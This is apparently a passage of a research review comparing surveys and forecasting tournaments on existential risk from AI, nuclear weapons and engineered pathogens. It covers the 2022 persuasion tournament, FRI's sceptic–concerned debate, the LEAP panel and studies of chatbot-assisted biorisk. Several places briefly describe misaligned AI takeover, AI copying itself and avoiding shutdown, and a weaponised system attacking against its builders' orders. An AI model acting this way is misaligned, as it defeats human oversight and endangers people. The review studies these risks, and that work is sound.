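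*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) came closest to repeating the 2020 question. McLean asked 17 AI safety experts to describe, in their own words, the most likely way that AI could bring about an existential catastrophe. The most common answer was takeover by misaligned AI. Seven experts accepted this scenario to some degree and two explicitly disputed it, though the subject didn't come up in every interview. One of the two, Alex Turner, thought that if an AI system took over, it would be because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1%, but gave about 5% to AI locking in extreme inequality. McLean found more opposition to the traditional focus on misaligned takeover than he had expected, which fits the wide disagreement in 2020.

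In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees where the field should spend more or less of its effort. Of the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from seizing power with the help of AI. The average answer was slightly in favour of less work on takeover by misaligned AI. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. These answers don't show that attendees now think misuse is likelier than misalignment, because someone can consider misalignment the greater danger and still believe that it already gets enough attention compared with a neglected problem. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos that argued for more work on human takeover.

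*AI and the future of national security* reports a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology conducted between April and July 2026. Respondents ranked adversarial misuse as the top threat to US national security, and 72% placed it among their top three.

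## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts debated the main threats to humanity, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. People who answer surveys about the end of humanity lose nothing if they are wrong and rarely have to defend their numbers to someone who disagrees, and FRI tried to change both.

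At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Superforecasters ranked AI below nuclear weapons as a cause of mass death but above them as a cause of extinction. The tournament's questions compared AI with other dangers but didn't cover how much of the danger from AI comes from misuse, misalignment, accidents or structural causes. The results can therefore show how high AI ranks among global threats, but they provide much less evidence about which route to an AI catastrophe is most likely.

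### The participants and the four stages

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to work in teams on explanations that would persuade others. FRI also contacted university departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk, then screened applicants' backgrounds for expertise. Its report lists 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate, and 15 on long-run risks in general.

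The tournament had 89 superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI in 2023, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so 80 must be the number of experts.

The tournament had four stages, according to Clancy (2023) in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more.

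The tournament had 59 questions, many covering several dates, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

An ordinary forecasting tournament pays people once the answer is known, but nobody would be left to pay if humanity died out. Before the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

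Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which forecasts were better. A 3% chance of extinction by then implies a 97% chance of survival, and a 0.38% chance implies 99.62%, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and further prizes for good explanations. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts but were scored on how closely they predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters.

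Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but expects a median of 0.5% from the superforecasters and 4% from the experts. She enters all three numbers, but her reciprocal score depends only on the 0.5% and the 4%, so she has no reason to misstate her own 10%. The hope is that predicting what thoughtful people will conclude takes much the same work as reaching a good conclusion. Hadshar reports evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also forecast well over short periods, but says nobody knows whether this extends to long ones.

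The method has an obvious weakness. If everyone shares the same mistake, the best scores go to those who know the mistake best.

### What counted as harm caused by AI

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. The extinction question was whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Neither definition includes a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of AI systems. Many safety researchers would call that an existential catastrophe, and the surveys in the previous section covered it. When a reader asked why FRI had left it out, Hadshar guessed that extinction and mass death were easier to define precisely.

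The word "cause" is harder to interpret. Hadshar's post gives the question in one line, and the detailed rules are in FRI's full report. The one-line version doesn't specify whether AI would count as the cause if people engineered a pathogen with its help or if it escalated a war. These two cases matter most for separating AI-caused from AI-assisted catastrophe.

The tournament had a separate question on pathogens, which Clancy quotes as asking whether a "genetically-engineered pathogen will be the cause of death" for more than 1% of humanity. A terrorist's virus fits that question even if AI helped to design it. Whether the deaths would also count as caused by AI depends on how much the AI system did. Similarly, if a false alarm from an AI warning system started a nuclear war, nuclear weapons would kill people, but one could still blame the AI.

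The teams' written explanations show that participants considered both AI-caused and AI-assisted cases. According to one team, many forecasters cited the possibility of an AI system developing or releasing a "super pathogen", by accident or on purpose, which is AI-caused. Another team traced some of the risk to the use of narrow AI "in areas with existing catastrophic risks (war, nuclear material, pathogens)", which sounds AI-assisted. A third worried that armed forces would adopt AI systems they didn't understand, which could lead to nuclear war.

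One team imagined a military program that trains a computer virus to take over a rival's control systems and launch a nuclear war. After passing its test in simulation, the virus attempts a real attack without alerting anyone. Nuclear warheads cause the deaths, but they are launched by a weapon that departed from its builders' orders, so a forecaster could count the scenario under AI, nuclear weapons or both.

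Readers of the results have also interpreted the AI category broadly. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander considers why superforecasters thought AI might kill many people without killing everyone. He suggests, among other explanations, that an AI system might help terrorists build a biological weapon.

The superforecasters' estimates are weak evidence that participants did not often count the same disaster under two risks. Frequent double counting would probably have made the estimates for separate risks add up to more than the estimate for the total, which FRI asked for independently. The median estimates for catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events such as asteroids sum to about 8%, while the median for the total was 9.05%. For extinction, the sum is about 0.47% and the total 1%. The evidence is weak because medians need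 not add up and the total could include dangers with no question of their own. The AI figures probably mostly cover AI systems acting on their own, but they also include an unknown share of AI-assisted harm.

### The forecasts to 2100

The table gives the median probability of each outcome by 2100. "Experts" means people who specialise in that danger. The superforecasters' and AI experts' figures come from Hadshar, and a reader took the nuclear experts' estimate from FRI's full report. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

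| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | – | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – |

The AI forecasts come from 88 superforecasters and a group of AI experts, of whom 30 answered the question on catastrophe and 29 the question on extinction. The widely quoted 3% for extinction is therefore the median forecast of 29 AI experts, not of all the experts in the tournament.

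The two expert estimates of extinction risk also come from different groups. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and nuclear experts put the chance from nuclear weapons at 0.55%. The gap could simply mean that AI experts worry more about AI than nuclear experts do about nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' column gives a better ranking because the same people judged every danger.

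The engineered pathogen row also needs caution, because most participants answered those questions once, in a survey after the main tournament, without any debate. FRI had left the questions out of the tournament because its funders feared that discussing such attacks in detail might help someone carry one out.

During the tournament itself, participants estimated the probability of a smaller biological disaster, one that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Clancy reports median probabilities by 2100 of 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among experts for engineered pathogens, and 3.62% and 8.14% for natural ones. The superforecasters' 4% for engineered pathogens isn't directly comparable with their 2.13% for AI, because the AI threshold is about 800 million deaths instead of 80 million. At the higher threshold, their median for engineered pathogens drops to 0.8%, well below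 AI.

Clancy estimates from the tournament's forecasts that experts on biological risks put the yearly risk of extinction from new biological dangers about 140 times as high as superforecasters did. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.01% by 140 gives 1.4%. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that specialists might rank engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons and not far below AI.

### When AI ranks first

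Superforecasters ranked AI second for catastrophe by 2100 and first for extinction. Their answers for earlier years show another change.

| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

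Forecasts for 2030 rated nuclear weapons 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe and 10 times as likely to cause extinction. Superforecasters also thought natural events (0.0004%) were more likely than AI to cause extinction by then. AI ranked above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction only in the forecasts for 2050 and later. Hadshar describes the difference in those years as roughly an order of magnitude, but her figures show AI as three times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100.

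AI's rank rises with the severity of the outcome because superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe far more likely to kill everyone. Dividing their median extinction forecast by their median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of how likely they thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. The result is 18% for AI, under 2% for nuclear weapons and just over 1% for engineered pathogens. Alexander points out that a nuclear war would spare people in bunkers and on remote islands, and a pandemic might miss some isolated tribes, but an AI system could search for survivors.

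Many participants doubted that an AI system would have a reason to kill everyone. One team wrote that even a system trying to avoid being switched off would be unlikely to see remote villages as a threat. Another noted that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, while the question would resolve as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Forecasters who gave higher estimates replied that advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of, or could kill people as a side effect, for example by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

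FRI also asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would spend money and researchers' time on reducing these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share on almost every question, including how to divide an extra $10,000 and how to assign 100 new researchers, even though superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. The one exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the most and AI the second most of a hypothetical $50 billion, in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at present, without thinking it deserved more money than nuclear weapons overall.

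### Why the debate changed so little

FRI hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' judgement would produce a consensus. But after months of argument, the AI experts' median forecast was still 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. (Hadshar describes the gaps as about four and ten times, which doesn't match her figures.) FRI called the lack of convergence a puzzle, because participants had good reasons to persuade one another and had exchanged millions of words.

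Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the debate was spread too thinly over the tournament's 59 questions. He wanted to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants.

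Other participants described similar problems in comments on the results. One recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A third participant said that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been participating for months, and posting was optional at that stage. These are a few people's memories, but they make the lack of agreement less surprising, and a better-run debate might have changed people's views more.

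The two groups also differed before the tournament started. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and whose members are often concerned about AI. Another reader noted that 51% of experts dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, the experts' 3% estimate might be higher than AI experts in general would give. But people can also join effective altruism because the arguments have already convinced them, in which case membership isn't a sign of bias.

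Anchoring may have pulled the experts' estimates towards 5%. According to one commenter, FRI's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. (In a separate FRI experiment, members of the public gave far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages.) But the superforecasters saw the same list, so anchoring can explain the gap between the two groups only if it affected the superforecasters less.

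FRI's report found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of how well AI would do on three standard tests by 2030, so their substantive disagreement wasn't mainly about whether AI progress would stall. A survey after the tournament gives a better idea of where they disagreed. In it, they estimated the risk of extinction assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. AGI was defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the economy as profoundly as that would.

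| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The first row differs from the earlier table because it covers only people who also answered the later survey. The question in the second row was about extinction from any cause, but judging by participants' other forecasts, causes other than AI account for little of the risk they forecast.

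Most of the disagreement between the groups was about what would happen after AGI arrived, since assuming its arrival narrowed the gap between them only from about ninefold to sixfold. Timing clearly mattered to superforecasters too, as they gave AGI in this sense only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070.

McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. That can fit the survey, because two people who both assume AGI may imagine very different systems, such as software that does office work cheaply or an AI that soon outthinks every government. Alexander likewise suspects that superforecasters gave lower odds to AI going far beyond human ability.

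Forecasters who gave low estimates tended to expect people to respond to the danger. They argued that governments would regulate AI, armed forces would keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and humanity would fight back if a system turned hostile. Others, often on the same teams, argued for higher estimates. They expected people to hand over control of critical systems for the sake of efficiency, and thought safety research was falling behind. Some also worried that the drive for profit would make misaligned AI more likely. Part of the AI risk recorded in the tournament therefore comes from structural pressures like these, even where a misaligned system directly causes the deaths.

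The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their estimates. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a longer debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters that FRI also ran that spring.

### How the early forecasts turned out

Until 2025, the main evidence on whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust came from the reciprocal scores, which measured how well people predicted others' forecasts. The people who scored best tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group.

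This is weaker evidence for the lower numbers than it appears, because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people and superforecasters had an advantage in the scoring. Both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well, but superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting one another's answers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may already have known one another's opinions.

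The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with events on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172 counting each date as a separate question. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI has since achieved.

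| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was also lower, at $35 million compared with the experts' $65 million. A 2023 leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

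The four results in the table all depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would imply that the experts' view had predicted events about 65 times as well, but that calculation assumes the results are independent. The results also concern what AI can do, and a mathematics medal, for example, doesn't show whether a capable system would want to harm people or whether people could stop it.

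On some questions outside AI, experts were less accurate than superforecasters because they expected faster progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may have been right about AI partly because they expect rapid change in their own fields, and AI happened to change rapidly.

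Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal but still didn't beat extending the trend.

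Forecasting Research Institute researchers also compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The accuracy scores also cover subjects such as hydrogen and bioweapons, so one would expect only a weak correlation even if good judgement about AI carried over from one question to another. The result therefore doesn't show that accuracy and views on long-run risk are unrelated, but it removes a common reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is that people with better records must be closer to the truth about 2100.

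The mistakes about AI progress give some reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates, which were low partly because the group expected AGI to arrive late. In a survey after the tournament, their median rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. Even a complete change of mind about timing might therefore raise it only about fourfold, leaving it well below the experts' 3%. A rise of that size could still change the ranking, because their estimate for AI catastrophe would need to increase by a factor of only 1.9 to match their estimate for nuclear weapons. FRI didn't ask how the catastrophe estimate would change if AGI came sooner.

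More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The outcome will be further evidence of which group judged the pace of AI better, but it will provide little direct evidence about extinction, because even the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at only 0.02%.

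## Later forecasting panels and forecasts of AI-assisted harm

Since the 2022 tournament, FRI's work on catastrophic risk from AI has included a debate among 22 forecasters in 2023, a large panel that it surveys repeatedly, and studies of whether AI makes human-caused epidemics more likely. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The epidemic studies come closest to measuring AI-assisted harm, because they compare forecasts of the same risk with and without certain AI capabilities. None of these projects ranks misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risk as causes of a global catastrophe.

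### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups of 11 people, one sceptical and one concerned, that disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group was made up of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Because the institute chose people for their opposing views, the results don't show how common either view is.

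The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

| Median answer, spring 2023 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
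| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The debate accounted for only part of the concerned group's small shift. Six members lowered their estimates, and three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

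The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. As in the 2022 tournament, permanent AI rule over a surviving humanity would not count. One reader, who otherwise largely agreed with the concerned group, thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. A separate question asked about the chance of more than 60% of humanity dying within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants, a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe.

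### What would have changed their minds

FRI also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. It asked participants how likely an event was and how they would estimate the long-run risk if it did or didn't happen. In FRI's illustration, a concerned participant starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to her original 25%, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

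One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments about AI risk but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of AI progress passed without such a finding. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

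Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned group's cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. This suggests that sceptics gave relatively more thought to weapons that people might use. But a crux shows what would change a forecaster's estimate, and the danger that contributes most to that estimate may be one she expects to learn nothing about by 2030.

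The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the disagreement to four questions about the longer term: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from a different one, pointing out that humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived, and they expected a more intelligent AI to be similarly dangerous to humans.

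Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 30% and 40%. This question covered several outcomes short of extinction, including the loss of half the human population and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. Concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. The sceptics' 0.12% therefore partly reflects the deadline. Several of them said they considered the risk worryingly high.

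This long-term survey did separate some causes of extinction, including intentional action by AI, unintentional effects of AI, and misuse. However, FRI adds the options together in its summary, and notes that people within each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely. The debate did not appear in a journal until Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

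FRI's largest current source of expert forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it surveys the same people about AI every few weeks or months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. FRI also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. About half of the variation in the experts' early forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

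The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it included a question about an AI-related catastrophe that, within a five-year period, kills "more than 10% of the people alive at the start". The main medians below come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) for experts and from insider.gr, a Greek news site summarising a Bloomberg article, for superforecasters.

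| Median probability, May–June 2026 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI catastrophe: experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe: experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause: experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. FRI describes the increase in risk from the slow scenario to the rapid one as roughly fivefold, which fits the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but the forecast for 2030 rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%.

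The superforecasters' estimate of 2.4% for 2100 is close to the 2.13% that Hadshar reports from the 2022 tournament, although AI had become far more capable in between. FRI's summary of the survey gives no median for the public on this question.

### Which causes the panel had in mind

FRI describes the AI catastrophe question in three ways: "AI-related", "directly caused by AI", and a catastrophe of which AI was "the proximate cause". The first could include a plague that people released after getting advice from a chatbot, but the other two would exclude it.

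The forecasters' explanations suggest that they interpreted the boundary differently. insider.gr reports that they mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear conflict escalated by AI, and rogue AI turning against humanity. One of the less worried participants wrote that the most plausible routes to so many deaths would probably involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. That describes an AI-assisted catastrophe, but the participant may or may not have included it in the AI estimate.

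The panel's division of total risk raises the same problem. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some who gave AI a large share argued that AI was becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. If they counted every catastrophe involving AI as an AI risk, their forecasts include wars and pandemics that others would attribute to people.

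The published median forecasts of mass death don't distinguish human misuse from AI systems acting on their own. The panel gave more information about likely causes for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

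Forecasters most often expected this smaller event to result from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI by people. Accidents therefore ranked much higher than in the surveys of AI researchers, where deliberate misuse usually came first. The low threshold probably explains part of this, because a single failure in a hospital network or an air traffic system could kill 50 people. Cyberattacks are hard to classify in this comparison because most are misuse, but an AI agent could carry one out without anyone intending it.

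The forecasts for this event can also be roughly compared with the Delphi panel's. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that the event would happen by 2050 and, if it did, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone by 2030, even though their threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, compared with LEAP's 50 deaths or $100 billion. Some Delphi experts added up losses over several years, whereas LEAP asked about a single event. That may explain much of the difference, but the Delphi panel may also have been more worried.

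The ninth survey also covered a political harm. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two of the world's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more such cases cited AI's usefulness for surveillance, censorship and repression. Rulers who used AI this way would be misusing it, but a loss of democracy that killed few people wouldn't count towards the 10% death threshold.

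### Epidemics with and without AI

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how much AI would add to that risk. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The participants answered before April 2025.

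They then gave new estimates assuming AI had reached certain capabilities by early 2026. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory work. Another was enabling half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
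| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards included measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove most of the added risk.

The estimates are rough. The median was a quarter of a percentage point lower for non-experts actually being able to make a virus than for an AI system doing well on a test, even though the former sounds more dangerous. With 46 experts, that difference probably means little, but it suggests that respondents did not work out how the two capabilities relate.

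Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' estimates imply that the yearly risk is now about 1.5%.

A later survey gave a much lower median for 2028, again 0.3%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasts of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, collected after the non-profit Active Site approached FRI in August 2025. The later question also counted $1 trillion in damage, which should have made a higher estimate more likely. The respondents were different people, and some may not have known about o3's result. Others may have decided, once AI passed the test, that passing it mattered less than experts had thought. People's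 forecasts of what they would believe after an event don't always match what people believe when it happens.

### Testing whether chatbots help novices

Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work. Its 153 participants spent eight weeks on tasks used in reconstructing a virus. The comparison group had the internet but no language models. The other group also had models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

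The models made no measurable difference. In the group with models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% with models and 12% without them. Superforecasters came closest, expecting 16% and 8%, while virologists expected 40% and 30%. Only 17 virologists took part, so their results are weak evidence that expertise in the field made forecasts worse.

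Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of the novices had failed, but forecasters still didn't consider the danger negligible, perhaps because a real attacker could have training, more time or a newer model.

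Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose a 2026 repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. The median estimate of epidemic risk rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore judged that a fivefold increase in the success rate would only roughly double the risk, because an epidemic also requires someone to want to cause one, obtain the materials and escape detection.

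### From a difference between forecasts to an effect of AI

AI's contribution to the risk in the 2025 study is the risk if AI reaches the capability minus the risk if it does not. The simplest estimate subtracts the 0.3% baseline from the 1.5% risk with the capability, which gives 1.2 percentage points a year. This is not strictly correct, because the baseline is the experts' overall forecast and already includes some chance that AI will reach the capability.

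Let C be the event that AI matches the virologists in time, and E the epidemic. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C).

Suppose an expert gives capability C a 10% chance. Worlds with C then contribute 0.1 × 1.5%, or 0.15%, to her overall risk of 0.3%, and worlds without C contribute the other 0.15%. Dividing the second part by 0.9 gives a risk of about 0.17% without C, which is 1.33 percentage points lower than the risk with C. If she gave C more than a 20% chance, her numbers would be inconsistent, because worlds with C would alone contribute more than 0.3%. This calculation is only approximate because the study's figures are medians of many people's answers.

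The corrected difference measures AI-assisted risk only if the two sets of worlds differ because of the capability, but they could also differ for other reasons. For example, a boom in biotechnology could give AI developers better training data and also lead more laboratories to handle dangerous viruses. The yearly risk of an epidemic might then be 0.4% with the boom and 0.2% without it. If AI mastered virology in every world with the boom and in no others, a perfect forecaster would report a difference of 0.2 percentage points between worlds with and without the capability, even if AI's advice helped nobody start an epidemic.

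In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) illustrates conditional forecasts by asking how the chance of a stock market crash changes if the Democrats win an election. Voters might turn to the opposition because the economy is already in trouble. A crash would then be more likely after a Democratic victory even if the new government did nothing to cause it.

Some experts answering FRI's questions may have imagined only a better chatbot, with everything else held constant, while others may have imagined the kind of world in which AI improves that quickly. Experts may also have read the question about safeguards in either way. A government that makes DNA companies screen their customers might also inspect laboratories more carefully, so the measures in the question may not account for all of the drop from 1.25% to 0.4%.

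Active Site's trial doesn't have this problem, because it assigned chatbot access at random. But it measured AI's effect on beginners' laboratory skills. No trial can measure AI's effect on epidemics, so forecasters still have to judge how a change in those skills would affect them.

"Human-caused" epidemics include those that start by accident, such as when a laboratory worker catches a virus from a test tube, so the 0.3% covers more than terrorism. Better AI could raise the total risk by encouraging more legitimate research as well as by helping attackers.

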